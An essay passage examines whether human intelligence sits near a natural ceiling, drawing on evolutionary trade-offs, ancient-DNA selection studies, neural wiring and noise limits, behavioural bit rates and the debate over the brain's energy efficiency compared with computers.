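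Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that something inherited matters. Deutsch answered that an unidentified feature of how adults treat children might explain the correlation. That is possible, but it is a weak answer unless someone can identify the feature. His main claim does not depend on it. The twins might inherit similar speed and memory, which would affect how much they learn by age 30 but not what they could learn in unlimited time.

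This makes the claim very hard to test, since nobody has unlimited time. If people worked for years on a machine-made proof and still couldn't follow it, a supporter of Deutsch could always say that they needed longer.

### Thirty-two million years by hand

Some computers can do a quadrillion (a million billion) steps of arithmetic in one second, which would take a person about 32 million years at one step per second without sleeping.

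A language model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, does roughly a trillion steps of arithmetic for each token. A quadrillion steps would therefore produce a reply of about 750 words. To write down the parameters at 500 to a page, the person would also need a billion sheets of paper, in a stack about 100 kilometres high. Kelly points out that all computers are equivalent only "if you ignore time".

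Anyone who completed the calculation would have written a good answer but might not understand it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following instructions. An article from the Foresight Institute estimates that such a room would run about a quadrillion times too slowly. Searle's example is usually used in arguments about whether computers understand anything, but it also raises a problem for Deutsch, because being able to carry out every step of another mind's thinking is different from being able to grasp its ideas. Deutsch treats these as separate abilities, so he needs a separate argument for the second.

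Minds can also differ in how well they use the speed they have. Someone who sorts 1,000 numbered cards by comparing every pair will make 499,500 comparisons. Sorting small piles and merging them takes about 10,000, so the same brain can finish some 50 times faster. Deutsch can say that anyone can learn the second method, which is true, but only after someone has thought of it.

Better methods cannot replace speed entirely. The Foresight article argues that there must be a limit to how much intelligence a program can get from each step. Without such a limit, a good enough program would let the man in the Chinese room reply as fast as a native speaker while shuffling his cards by hand.

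Deutsch may therefore be right that people can in principle understand any idea, but machines could still be far ahead of them in practice, because some answers are useful only if they arrive in time. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes 32 million years to produce.

### One person or many

Comparing machines with one person may be unfair, because people rarely achieve much alone. A February 2026 article from The Conversation called the comparison a category error. Scientists rely on a shared language, methods from earlier generations and colleagues who check their results. Groups can also outperform their best members. The article concludes that a machine that passes an exam or writes an essay better than one person has not surpassed human intelligence by doing so.

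Adding people speeds up calculation. If all eight billion people each did one step a second and could divide the work perfectly, they would finish the quadrillion steps in about 35 hours, compared with 32 million years for one person working alone. The computer would still be 125,000 times faster.

People can also hold knowledge together that is too large for any one person. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra, runs to more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors, and few people, if any, have read it all. The proof supports Deutsch's claim if the claim is about humanity, because people found an explanation too long for almost any individual, but it fits less easily if the claim is about each person.

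But a group is not always better than its best member. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won an internet chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. Groups do best when members can divide up the work or recognise a good idea when someone else has it.

The Conversation's article also describes AI as processing information in isolation, which is no longer accurate. Developers now run AI systems in teams that divide up a job and check one another's work. The systems are also trained on the writing of millions of people, so they draw on some of the shared knowledge that makes human groups strong. A comparison that includes the help people get from colleagues and libraries should also include these sources of help for AI.

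The fair comparison depends on the question. A patient choosing between a doctor and a program for a diagnosis can compare the program with that doctor, or with the hospital if several specialists would discuss the case. To find out whether machines could cure a disease that no one has been able to cure, one has to compare them with everyone who has worked on it, along with their laboratories and records. A machine could outperform every individual doctor for years before meeting this much higher standard.

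## Why selection for replication stopped short of greater intelligence

Natural selection spreads the genes that leave the most copies, so it increases intelligence only while more intelligence leads to more surviving descendants. This can stop being true long before greater intelligence becomes impossible, and human brains may have stopped improving for that reason. If they had instead met a barrier that would also stop machines, it would be no coincidence for machines to reach their limit just above the best human.

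### How selection settles on a level

Suppose people in some population raise two children each on average, and a new gene variant makes its carriers a little more intelligent. If this helps them find more food and raise an average of 2.02 children, the variant will become more common in each generation. If the variant also gives babies larger heads, so that more of them die at birth and carriers raise an average of only 1.98 children, it will become rarer, even though the surviving carriers are still more intelligent. Selection favors a variant that increases intelligence only if the variant's overall effect is to increase fitness, which is an organism's expected success in passing on its genes.

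Early improvements in intelligence tend to bring large benefits. An animal that remembers where the water is may survive a drought that kills the others. An animal that already finds water, food and mates gains less from becoming cleverer, but each addition of brain tissue needs as much food as the last. Selection stops increasing intelligence when the drawbacks of the next improvement outweigh its benefits to fitness.

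The table gives invented numbers for an animal with ten possible levels of intelligence above zero, where level 10 is the highest any brain could reach. Gains and losses are measured in surviving offspring per 100 parents.

| Level | Gain from this step | Total gain minus costs, at 18 a step | Total gain minus costs, at 9 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 32 | 41 |
| 2 | 40 | 54 | 72 |
| 3 | 30 | 66 | 93 |
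| 4 | 20 | 68 | 104 |
| 5 | 15 | 65 | 110 |
| 6 | 10 | 57 | 111 |
| 7 | 8 | 47 | 110 |
| 8 | 6 | 35 | 107 |
| 9 | 4 | 21 | 102 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 95 |

When each step up in intelligence takes away 18 offspring, fitness peaks at level 4. Moving to level 5 would make the animal more intelligent and add 15 offspring but take away 18, a net loss of 3. An animal at level 10 would be as intelligent as any brain can be but would leave hardly more offspring than one at level 0. If food became plentiful and each step took away only 9 offspring, fitness would peak at level 6.

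The peak does not depend on how many levels there are above it. With a cost of 18, selection would settle on level 4 whether the highest possible level were 4, 5 or 500. A biologist who found these animals at level 4 could not tell from that alone whether they had reached the highest possible level. Finding that the next step had a high cost would explain why they had stopped, but not how many steps remained.

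### What a bigger brain costs

According to *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. Kilogram for kilogram, it uses about 12 times as much energy as the rest of the body. Someone who eats 2,000 calories a day uses about 400 of them for the brain. If energy use rises in step with size, a brain 10% larger would need another 40 calories (less than half a banana) every day, even during a famine.

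The brain uses energy that other organs also need. The brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together account for 70% of the energy a body uses at rest, so an animal with a larger brain must eat more or spend less energy on something else. Bats that hunt in open spaces, where avoiding obstacles takes little thought, have relatively small brains.

A larger brain also adds less intelligence than one might expect. Among people, brain size and cognitive ability correlate at about 0.4, so someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average is typically only about 0.4 standard deviations above average in ability.

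The disadvantages of a large brain are greatest early in life. A newborn's brain uses about 60% of the baby's energy, which the mother has to supply. The baby's head must also fit through her pelvis, and walking upright limits how wide the opening can be. Before modern obstetrics, a head that was too large could kill both mother and baby.

Babies could avoid this problem by being born with smaller brains and doing more of their growing afterwards, but with a longer childhood, more of them would die before growing up. If 3% of children died each year, 14% of those who would otherwise have grown up would die during five more years of childhood, and the survivors would need to have 16% more children to make up for it. Bostrom and colleagues think slower growth was far riskier for our ancestors than it is now.

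Childbirth may still be limiting the evolution of some abilities. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* (Casten, Koomar and colleagues, 2026) studied stretches of DNA that changed quickly after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. These stretches make up less than 0.1% of the genome, but variants in them explained about 4% of the differences in how well a group of 350 schoolchildren could repeat spoken sentences, roughly as much as the rest of the genome did.

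Casten and colleagues examined DNA from 3,244 people who had lived in Europe and western Asia over almost 19,000 years. Despite their usefulness, these language-related variants had not become more common, while other variants associated with cognitive ability had. In a separate group of children, those with more of the language variants tended to have had larger heads and more complicated births. Casten and colleagues suggest that the harm at birth cancelled out the benefit to language.

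The explanation is plausible but tentative. The statistical method selected the combination of birth problems and test scores that best fitted the variants, which exaggerates the strength of the link, and Casten and colleagues advise caution about its size. The effects on language were also weaker in larger groups, possibly because those groups took shorter tests.

### Costs to other mental abilities

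Some improvements, such as better concentration, would need no extra food and no larger head, but would make people worse at something else. Suppose each bush has 100 berries, a forager picks 45% of the remaining berries each minute, and the next bush is five minutes' walk away. Leaving after one minute yields 45 berries every six minutes, or 7.5 a minute. Leaving after three minutes yields 10.4 a minute, and leaving after ten yields only 6.7. A forager who concentrated on each bush until it was bare would gather over a third fewer berries in the same time than one who got bored after three minutes.

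Drugs that improve concentration show a similar pattern. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil, which keeps people awake, improved test results among people with lower IQs but not among those with higher IQs. In a 2009 study by Farah and colleagues, amphetamine improved performance on a word-association test for people who had done badly without the drug and worsened it for people who had done well. These drugs affect much of the brain, though, so a more precise change might have fewer drawbacks.

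Better memory can also cause problems. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria described Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who found faces hard to remember because he noticed every change of expression. Bostrom and colleagues mention a strain of mice genetically engineered to have better memories, which were also more sensitive to pain. These two cases cannot show that better memory always has drawbacks. A computer, for example, can store every picture of a face along with a separate summary of what the pictures have in common.

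When two abilities compete for the same brain tissue, a large shift in either direction usually loses more fitness than it gains. Suppose they share 100 units of tissue, and each contributes to fitness in proportion to the square root of its share. With an even split, each contributes 7.1. Moving 30 units from one to the other raises the favoured ability's contribution to 8.9 and lowers the other's to 4.5, a gain of 1.9 and a loss of 2.6. Selection would remove this change from the population, though a person who cared only about the favoured ability might still want it.

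### The Algernon argument

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, drew a general conclusion from such costs: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The law is named after a laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes the mouse, and then a man, more intelligent, but only temporarily. Yudkowsky reasoned that any simple mutation with a large effect on intelligence has probably already occurred in someone, and would have spread if it had increased fitness. Since it did not spread, it must have done some harm.

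The law covers only simple changes, and an evolutionary disadvantage need not be bad for the person who has it. Yudkowsky listed several ways around it. People have tools that evolution lacked, such as computers. They can also combine changes that would each be harmful alone but work well together, and they may want things that don't help their genes.

*Algernon's Law* is about intelligence, but *What is Algernon's Law?* explains that some people have since applied the law to every kind of biological enhancement, and that some treat it as a strict rule and others as a rough guide. The essayist Gwern, who calls it the Algernon Argument, has used it to explain why most drugs and supplements that promise greater intelligence are likely to disappoint.

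JanBrauner (2019), in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, replies that iodine supplements and coffee both seem to work. Iodine is a poor counterexample because it helps people whose diet contains too little, and a mutation can't supply the missing iodine. Coffee is a better one, although its effects are modest. Bostrom and colleagues are wary of stimulants that reduce sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

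Whether or not the argument holds for drugs, it has little bearing on machines. It assumes that the change has already arisen by mutation and that selection eliminated it. No series of mutations leads from a brain to a silicon chip, so selection has never acted on one.

### Why people might lack a useful ability

Bostrom and colleagues apply the argument to any proposed enhancement by asking why, if it would be so good for us, we have not already evolved it. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. A proposal that can't meet it probably has some hidden drawback, but they describe three kinds of answer that would.

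Conditions may have changed. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section, so a slightly larger brain would be much less of a burden than it was 50,000 years ago. Ignoring distractions is also more useful to an accountant working on a spreadsheet than it was to our ancestors, who needed to notice predators at the edge of their vision. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that fairly small changes to the brain could make people much better at mathematics and reading, because selection has had little time to improve either.

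Evolution may also have been unable to produce greater intelligence. No organism is likely to grow diamond teeth or a fast silicon chip, however useful they would be. In other cases a better design is possible, but every small step towards it makes things worse. People might be better off without an appendix, for example, because it does little good and can become fatally infected. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected than a larger one, so selection acts against the small reductions that would eventually get rid of it, whereas a surgeon can remove the whole organ at once.

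Finally, the ability may benefit people without helping their genes spread. Contraception is useful to people who want to choose how many children to have, but evolution would have been very unlikely to produce an ability to turn fertility off at will. Similarly, a person who spent 40 years proving a great theorem and had no children would have a fitness of zero.

Machines do not face these three limits in the same way. Electricity is cheap, and childbirth does not limit the size of a data centre as it does the size of a baby's head. Engineers can use materials that no animal could grow, and they can redesign a chip from scratch instead of improving it in small steps. They can also build a machine to do mathematics whether or not that ability would help it reproduce. The fact that people lack an ability is therefore weak evidence that the ability is impossible. Fast long multiplication, for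 example, never evolved in people but is easy for a machine.

### How long a useful gene takes to spread

People may not even have reached the level of intelligence that would have been best for their fitness, because selection is slow. Suppose that each copy of a gene variant raises its carrier's fitness by a small fraction, s. If p is the variant's share of all copies of the gene, its odds are p/(1 − p), and they grow by a factor of about 1 + s in each generation. Taking natural logarithms gives the logistic formula:

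ln(p(t) / (1 − p(t))) = ln(p(0) / (1 − p(0))) + s × t

Here p(0) is the variant's share at the start and p(t) is its share after t generations. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a variant with a 0.1% advantage takes 9,200 generations to grow from 0.01% of the population to 50%. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and must become even, so they grow 9,999-fold. The natural logarithm of 9,999 is 9.21, and dividing this by 0.001 gives 9,210 generations. At 29 years a generation, that is about 267,000 years, nearly as long as our species has existed.

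The chapter calls this variant recessive, but the figure of 9,200 generations is right for a variant that helps a little with every copy. A fully recessive variant helps only people who inherit a copy from both parents, and at a share of 0.01%, only one person in 100 million would have two copies. The variant's share would grow by about s × p² × (1 − p) in each generation, so it would take some ten million generations, or 290 million years, to reach 50%.

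Both calculations leave out chance. A new variant begins in one person, who may have no children or may not pass it to them. Even if each copy gives an advantage of 0.1%, the variant has only about a 0.2% chance of becoming established in a large population. Many useful variants may therefore have disappeared soon after they appeared.

Stronger selection works faster. With an advantage of 1%, the same variant would reach a frequency of 50% in about 920 generations, or 27,000 years. Intelligence can also change faster than any single variant spreads, because it depends on thousands of variants, and small shifts in the frequency of many of them can add up to a large change in average intelligence.

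### Which genes have spread recently

Researchers can now observe such shifts in ancient DNA. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed the DNA of 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. For each person they calculated polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Over 10,000 years, the average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the increase happened more than 2,000 years ago.

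It is unclear which trait selection was acting on. The scores are based on what the variants predict in modern societies, but for most of that time nobody in the region could read or went to school. Many of the same variants predict a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have favored them for their effect on metabolism. Akbari and colleagues found no trend in the score for brain volume, which is consistent with food and childbirth limiting brain size, but also with selection on a trait that had little to do with the brain.

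In Iceland, selection has recently worked against genetic variants associated with more schooling. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) calculated a polygenic score for schooling for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. Women had 0.084 fewer children on average, or about 3% fewer, for each standard deviation increase in score. Men had 0.054 fewer, or about 2%. People with higher scores tended to start families later, and the difference disappears when children born to mothers of 21 or younger and fathers of 22 or younger are left out.

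Education explains only part of this, because a higher score was still associated with fewer children among women with the same amount of schooling. People with higher scores also tended to smoke less and live longer, so the variants appear to have benefited their carriers in several ways while reducing the number of copies in the next generation.

The effect on intelligence is small. The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations a decade, which Kong and colleagues estimate would lower the average IQ by 0.038 points. The score captures only a small part of the genetic influence on schooling, accounting for 3.74% of the differences between people. If the rest of that influence follows the same pattern, IQ would fall by 0.30 points a decade. Over the middle of the twentieth century, measured IQ scores in other countries rose by about 3 points a decade, ten times the larger estimated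 decline, probably because of changes in people's surroundings.

The score also reflects traits other than intelligence. Kong and colleagues think one is a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards, which could lead people to have children later whatever their ability. They expect the strength and even the direction of selection to depend on social conditions.

British data support this. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) studied 409,629 people and found that genetic scores predicting more education and higher earnings also predicted fewer children. The effects were strongest among people with low incomes and little education, and they reversed among older parents. Their explanation is that people who can earn more can better afford a child, but also lose more pay by taking time off to look after one. Among people on low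 incomes, the lost pay seems to matter more.

The relationship between education and number of children can even run in opposite directions for men and women in the same country. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) lists studies that found this in Norway, Finland, Sweden and the United States.

These findings show that selection has no fixed tendency to increase the abilities people value, though they do not show that intelligence generally reduces fitness. If the Icelandic and ancient scores for schooling were directly comparable, a fall at Iceland's rate would undo the whole 10,000-year rise in a little over 600 years. Such a fall would reflect when people have children, and would not be evidence of the highest level a brain could reach.

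### Whether people are near the minimum for civilisation

In *Science AMA series*, a 2014 question session on Reddit, Bostrom drew a bolder conclusion from the slowness of evolution. He suggested that we are probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled that role because we got there first.

Genetic evolution takes tens or hundreds of thousands of years to change a species much, whereas human culture went from the first farms to computers in about 10,000. Suppose that intelligence rises slowly in a line of apes until one species is just able to build a civilisation. Its culture will then develop so quickly that its genes will hardly change before it has cities and universities. When its members begin to wonder how intelligent they are, they will still be close to the minimum intelligence that building a civilisation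 requires.

The evidence suggests that civilisation began long after people became intelligent enough for it, whereas this idea implies little delay. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (2026) recounts that modern humans spread out of Africa over the last 50,000 years, and that populations in different parts of the world independently developed farming and cities within the last 10,000. Their common ancestors were probably already intelligent enough, because it is unlikely that all these populations separately became so at about the same time. Something else had probably been missing, perhaps the warmer and steadier climate that followed the last ice age, or larger populations.

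A delay of 40,000 years is short for evolution. Over that time, about 1,400 generations, a 0.1% advantage would only quadruple a variant's odds. But if intelligence was not the last requirement for civilisation to be met, nobody knows how long people had already been intelligent enough. Our ancestors might have reached the minimum 60,000 or 300,000 years ago, and kept becoming more intelligent for reasons unrelated to civilisation, such as competition within their own groups.

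A species can also be well above the minimum intelligence for building a civilisation but lack something else it needs. An animal with fins might be clever enough to design a furnace but have no means of building one. If hands, speech or a habit of living in large groups arrived last, the first species to build a civilisation could have much more intelligence than it needed. We know of only one species that has built one, so researchers cannot compare us with others. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and built no cities, but they also lived in small, scattered groups.

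Even if people are near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, there may be little room for greater intelligence. In noughts and crosses, a player with just enough skill never to lose is already at the limit. A species that has only just become able to do something has had no time for selection to perfect the ability, so the threshold argument gives a reason to doubt that people evolved to the limit of intelligence, but it doesn't show how far below that limit they are.

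### Limits that evolution has reached

Evolution sometimes reaches a physical limit. The rod cells in a human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. In other cases evolution has stopped far short of one. The fastest cheetahs run at about 100 kilometres an hour, while a jet-powered car broke the sound barrier in 1997. A cheetah that ran a little faster might catch a few more gazelles, but it would need more food and break its legs more often.

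People may be closer to the limit in some mental skills than in others. Seeing in dim light has helped animals survive for hundreds of millions of years, and judging whether a companion is trustworthy has probably mattered for as long as our ancestors have lived in groups. Selection has had much less time to improve algebra. If people are close to a limit anywhere, it is more likely to be in the older skills. That would fit Noah Smith's suggestion that AI may surpass people by much more at mathematics than at everyday judgement.

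But the cheetah shows that a skill can be old without being close to its limit, since animals have been running for hundreds of millions of years. A better judge of character might have needed a larger brain, and the benefit might not have justified the extra food. The demands of food, birth and childhood are enough to explain why selection stopped, even if greater intelligence was possible. They do not rule out a limit just above us, though. In the invented example, selection leaves the animals at level 4 whether or not level 6 is possible. To find out, someone would have to build a thinker without the same constraints and see what it can do.

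## Which of the brain's limits also bind computers

Computers do not have to be born or find food, but they obey the same laws of physics as brains. If physics is what limits brains, it might limit machines at about the same level. The physical limits biologists have found come mostly from the brain's wiring and the behaviour of very small nerve cells.

### Why brains cannot simply grow

A neuron, or nerve cell, sends signals along a fibre called an axon. Larger brains need longer axons, so signals take longer to arrive. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but Douglas Fox reported in Scientific American in 2011 that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40%.

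Suppose a brain doubled in length, width and height but kept the same number of long axons. Each axon would be twice as long, and would have to be four times as wide to deliver its signals in the same time. Each would then take up 32 times as much space, but the brain would have only eight times the volume. In real brains, axons do thicken as brains get larger, but not enough to make up for the extra distance.

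Another problem is that the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of units. Linking each of 10 units directly to all the others takes 90 one-way connections, and linking 100 units takes 9,900. Brains avoid this by connecting most neurons only to their neighbours. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, estimates that each small module of the human cortex connects directly to about a thousand others, and that a signal between two modules takes about two steps on average.

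Wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. By Hofman's figures, white matter, which consists mainly of long axons, makes up 22% of a monkey brain of 100 cubic centimetres and about a third of a human brain. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate* puts it at 48% of the human cerebrum, the largest part of the brain. Even so, larger brains have proportionally fewer long-range connections.

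Smaller neurons would shorten the wiring, and primates have already benefited from them. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, compared with 1.4 kilograms for a human brain. But neurons use ion channels, tiny protein valves that let charged atoms through the cell's surface, and heat makes these valves open at random. Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better* that one stray opening rarely matters in an ordinary axon but would often set off a false signal in a much thinner one.

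Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The thinnest axons in the brain probably misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second. Stiffer ion channels, the valves in an axon's membrane, would misfire less but take more energy to open.

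In Hofman's model, the primate brain's processing power peaks at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, more than twice the present human size, and humans have about two-thirds of that maximum. An earlier model by Cochrane and colleagues put humans 20 to 30% below the maximum. By these estimates, processing power could rise by a quarter to a half. Both models assume that the brain keeps its present design, and neither shows how much the extra power would raise intelligence. Laughlin expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit.

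Hofman also thinks that heat and energy supply alone would not stop the brain from growing until it was at least ten times its present size. Selection could still have stopped favoring larger brains much earlier because they need more food.

Chips have a similar problem with noise. Fox warned that when transistors, the switches in a chip, shrank to about 10 nanometres, a single atom of boron could make them unpredictable. Engineers have since changed the transistor's shape so that the part that carries the current needs hardly any boron. Evolution, by contrast, has had to keep using neurons. Bees, octopuses, crows and mammals all evolved the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and smell, which suggests that neurons leave little room for a better design, but this isn't evidence about silicon.

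### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, based on tasks with a clear standard of success. For example, an advanced typist makes ten keystrokes a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable.

Slow fingers do not seem to be the main cause, since memorising is also slow. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it. Identifying one arrangement of the cube takes 65 bits, and a record holder learned one in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. In another contest, the record holder memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second.

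The rate depends on the task and on what is counted. Zheng and Meister's own list goes up to 50 bits per second, for recognising objects. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites studies that found speech carries about 39 bits per second when measured by its sounds, but only about 13 when measured by its words. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate".

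A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person puts out. A person's output seems to be this low because people can pursue only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and that hardly anything is known about why they can't.

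Computers can work on many things at once, but popular comparisons exaggerate their lead. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* contrasts the brain's 10 bits per second with about 8 million for a YouTube video. Most of the video's bits describe fine detail in the picture, while the human figure omits comparable detail, such as how hard a typist hits each key. If a language model instead writes 400 characters of English a second, at one bit per character, it produces 400 bits per second, or 40 times the typist's rate. A thousand copies working on different tasks would produce 400,000 bits per second.

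### Comparing the hardware

In *Brain Efficiency*, the blogger Jacob Cannell compares the brain with computer chips from 2021. The table combines some of his figures with other figures.

| | Human brain | Computer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest signals | 100 metres a second | About 150 million metres a second | *Brain Efficiency* |
| Fastest switching | About 1,000 times a second | About a billion times a second | *Brain Efficiency* |
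| Size | About 1.5 litres | From a chip to a large building | Hofman for the brain |
| Power | About 15 watts | About 300 watts for one graphics chip | Hofman; *Brain Efficiency* |
| Memory | At most about 60 terabytes | No fixed limit, since engineers can add more | Zheng and Meister for the brain |
| Errors | About six false signals a second in each of the thinnest axons | About two a month in a whole chip, even with the smallest transistors theory allows | Scientific American; *Brain Efficiency* |
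| Output | About 10 bits a second | 100 million bits a second over home wifi | Zheng and Meister |

A computer's parts switch a million times faster than neurons, but a neuron may combine signals from thousands of others before it fires, while one step in a chip may be only part of a single multiplication. The computer therefore doesn't necessarily think a million times faster. To account for this, Cannell counts events at synapses, the junctions between neurons. The brain has about 200 trillion synapses, each active about once every two seconds, and he judges each event to be equivalent to one to ten multiplications. This gives 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion multiplications a second, which one graphics chip could roughly match in 2021.

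That chip had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store a network that large. A thousand chips could store it, and Cannell calculates that they could then run a thousand copies at about human speed. The chips could not run one copy a thousand times faster, because they would spend too much time moving stored numbers around. His estimate of the work a synapse does is also uncertain, since nobody knows how much of a synapse's activity matters for thinking.

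Long wires are a problem for computers as well as for brains. Cannell estimates that reading a brain-sized network from memory three centimetres away, 100 times a second, would take 300 kilowatts. The brain saves this energy by storing the strength of each connection in the synapse that uses it.

But computers lose much less time to distance. A signal at half the speed of light crosses a 300-metre building in two millionths of a second. The fastest signal in a brain takes about 1.5 thousandths of a second to travel 15 centimetres. The signal in the building travels 2,000 times as far in about 1/750 of the time, not counting delays at the equipment along the way.

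Computers can also copy what they have learned. A language model with 500 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up a terabyte, and a connection of 100 billion bits per second can copy it in 80 seconds. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed information at top speed for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Passing that on at 10 bits per second would take another century.

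### Whether the brain is close to the limit of energy efficiency

Cannell mainly argues that the brain does about as much computing per unit of energy as any conventional machine could. If he is right, computers that match the brain's efficiency will have little room to improve on it.

The Landauer limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information. Suppose a computer resets a switch to "off" without checking whether it was on. The switch no longer shows its earlier position, but the laws of physics do not let that information disappear, so it must pass into the surroundings as heat. At room temperature, erasing one bit releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt device could erase at most about seven billion trillion bits a second.

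*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by the blogger DaemonicSigil, puts the minimum needed to multiply two eight-bit numbers at less than 16 erasures. By that standard, 1,000 trillion multiplications a second, the top of Cannell's range, would need about 50 millionths of a watt. The brain uses 20 watts, some 400,000 times as much.

Cannell puts the minimum much higher. He argues that a reliable bit needs around 50 times the Landauer energy, and that a synapse must use about 100,000 charged particles to multiply with eight-bit precision. Signals also lose energy along their wires. On these assumptions, the brain needs up to a watt for multiplication and about another watt for wiring, so it uses at most about ten times the minimum.

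DaemonicSigil replies that physics does not require any of this. A machine can recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place, and it can multiply with digital circuits that need far fewer particles. Moving a bit also requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

A contest in 2023 offered prizes for technical arguments about Cannell's claims. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes one entry's calculation that a 100-metre cable loses less than a hundredth of the energy per bit per millimetre that Cannell had given as the theoretical minimum. Such a cable is about as thick as a thumb and would be useless inside a chip, but a limit set by physics would apply to it too. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, ended up "much more skeptical".

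Physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2020 also doubted that the brain was near the Landauer limit. Jess Riedel thought this very unlikely, according to *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, Wolpert pointed to the complicated machinery that a neuron uses to send a single bit along an axon.

Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which erase bits as they work. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run its steps backwards, so it could avoid much of the energy loss from erasing bits. It is unclear whether anyone can make one practical. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, estimated in *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing.

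The brain may still be close to the practical limit for a conventional machine that does what synapses do. But thinking may not require so much synaptic activity, because a better method might need far fewer steps, as a better method of sorting cards does. Cannell's evidence that the brain also uses good methods comes mostly from vision, where people recognise complex scenes in a dozen to a hundred steps. He accepts that the brain is probably inefficient at newer tasks, such as multiplying large numbers.

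### What more power can do

Efficiency limits total ability only if the power supply is fixed. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and cannot use ten times as much. A large data centre may draw 100 megawatts, five million times as much as a brain. The table shows how many brains' worth of computing 100 megawatts would supply at different levels of efficiency, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

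| Efficiency compared with the brain | Power to match one brain | Brains matched by 100 megawatts | Electricity per brain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 watts | 5,000,000 | 0.2 cents |
| 50 times worse | 1 kilowatt | 100,000 | 10 cents |
| 1,000 times worse | 20 kilowatts | 5,000 | $2 |
| A million times worse | 20 megawatts | 5 | $2,000 |

Cannell estimated that 2021 chips could match the brain's computing on about 1 kilowatt, if someone knew how to write the program. So even if the brain is as efficient as he believes, one data centre could do the computing of 100,000 brains.

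The machine might not be 100,000 times as intelligent. Its operators could run many ordinary minds, fewer but faster ones, or a single very large one, and nobody knows how much better the large one would think. Cannell also estimates that an efficient brain-like machine would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster than a brain, and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. If the fastest version were the size of a brain, it would be hotter than the surface of the sun. Engineers would have to pump away the heat and spread the machine out, which would lengthen its wires and slow it down.

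Efficiency matters more for a machine that carries its own power supply. A robot whose computer drew 20 kilowatts would drain a two-kilowatt-hour battery in six minutes.

### Learning from little data

People are still clearly better than AI at learning from little data. Meta trained Llama 3 on roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by age 13. Someone reading five words a second without a break would need about 70,000 years to finish that text.

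This ratio exaggerates the lead, because the model also learned about law, medicine and many other subjects that no 13-year-old has mastered. The ratio also leaves out what people take in through their senses, which Cannell estimates at about 10¹⁵ bits in a lifetime, a thousand times as much as the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Zheng and Meister instead count only what a person could take in and remember, which comes to about a thirtieth of GPT-3's text.

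People born blind provide some evidence for the lower count. Vision supplies about nine-tenths of all sensory input, by one set of estimates in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* People born blind still learn to talk and reason without it, so most of those bits cannot be essential.

The amount of information evolution can supply is also limited. Zheng and Meister calculate that the human genome could supply at most about 0.8 gigabytes, even if all of it helped to build the brain. A computer could easily store that much, but discovering what to store is harder, since it took evolution hundreds of millions of years.

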